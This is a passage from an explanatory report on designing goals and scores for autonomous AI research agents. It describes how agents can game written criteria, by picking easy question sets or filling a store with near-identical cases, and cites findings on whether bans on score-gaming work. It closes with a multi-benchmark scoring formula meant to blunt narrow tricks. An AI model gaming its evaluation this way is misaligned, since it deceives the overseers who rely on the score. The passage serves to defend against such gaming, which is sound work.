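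### Does every written criterion become a target?

Agents will aim at whatever the goal rewards, and they could exploit several clauses in the example. They might choose question sets where a method is likely to succeed, or fill the store with nearly identical cases. Leaving the criteria unwritten would not prevent this, because a judge must still apply some standard, and agents can discover it by trial and error. People can at least inspect a written standard for flaws before the run.

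An explicit ban on gaming the score may help. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely gamed the score when their instructions prohibited it. But in METR's 2025 test, similar requests made almost no difference. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a ban is worth including in the goal but can't be relied on.

The best-supported defence is to score methods on several different tests. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because their agents' methods carried over poorly when the score came from only one. With 20 cases, though, a plain geometric mean would be too harsh, since a single case without improvement would reduce the score to zero. For their week-long runs on ten kinds of behaviour, Chen and colleagues used a milder formula, which for any number of cases is

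score = (share of cases improved) × (geometric mean of the improvements in those cases).

A method that closes 40% of the headroom on 15 of 20 cases and does not improve the other five would score 0.75 × 40%, or 30%. A method that improves only one case could score at most 5%, so agents would gain little from a narrow trick.
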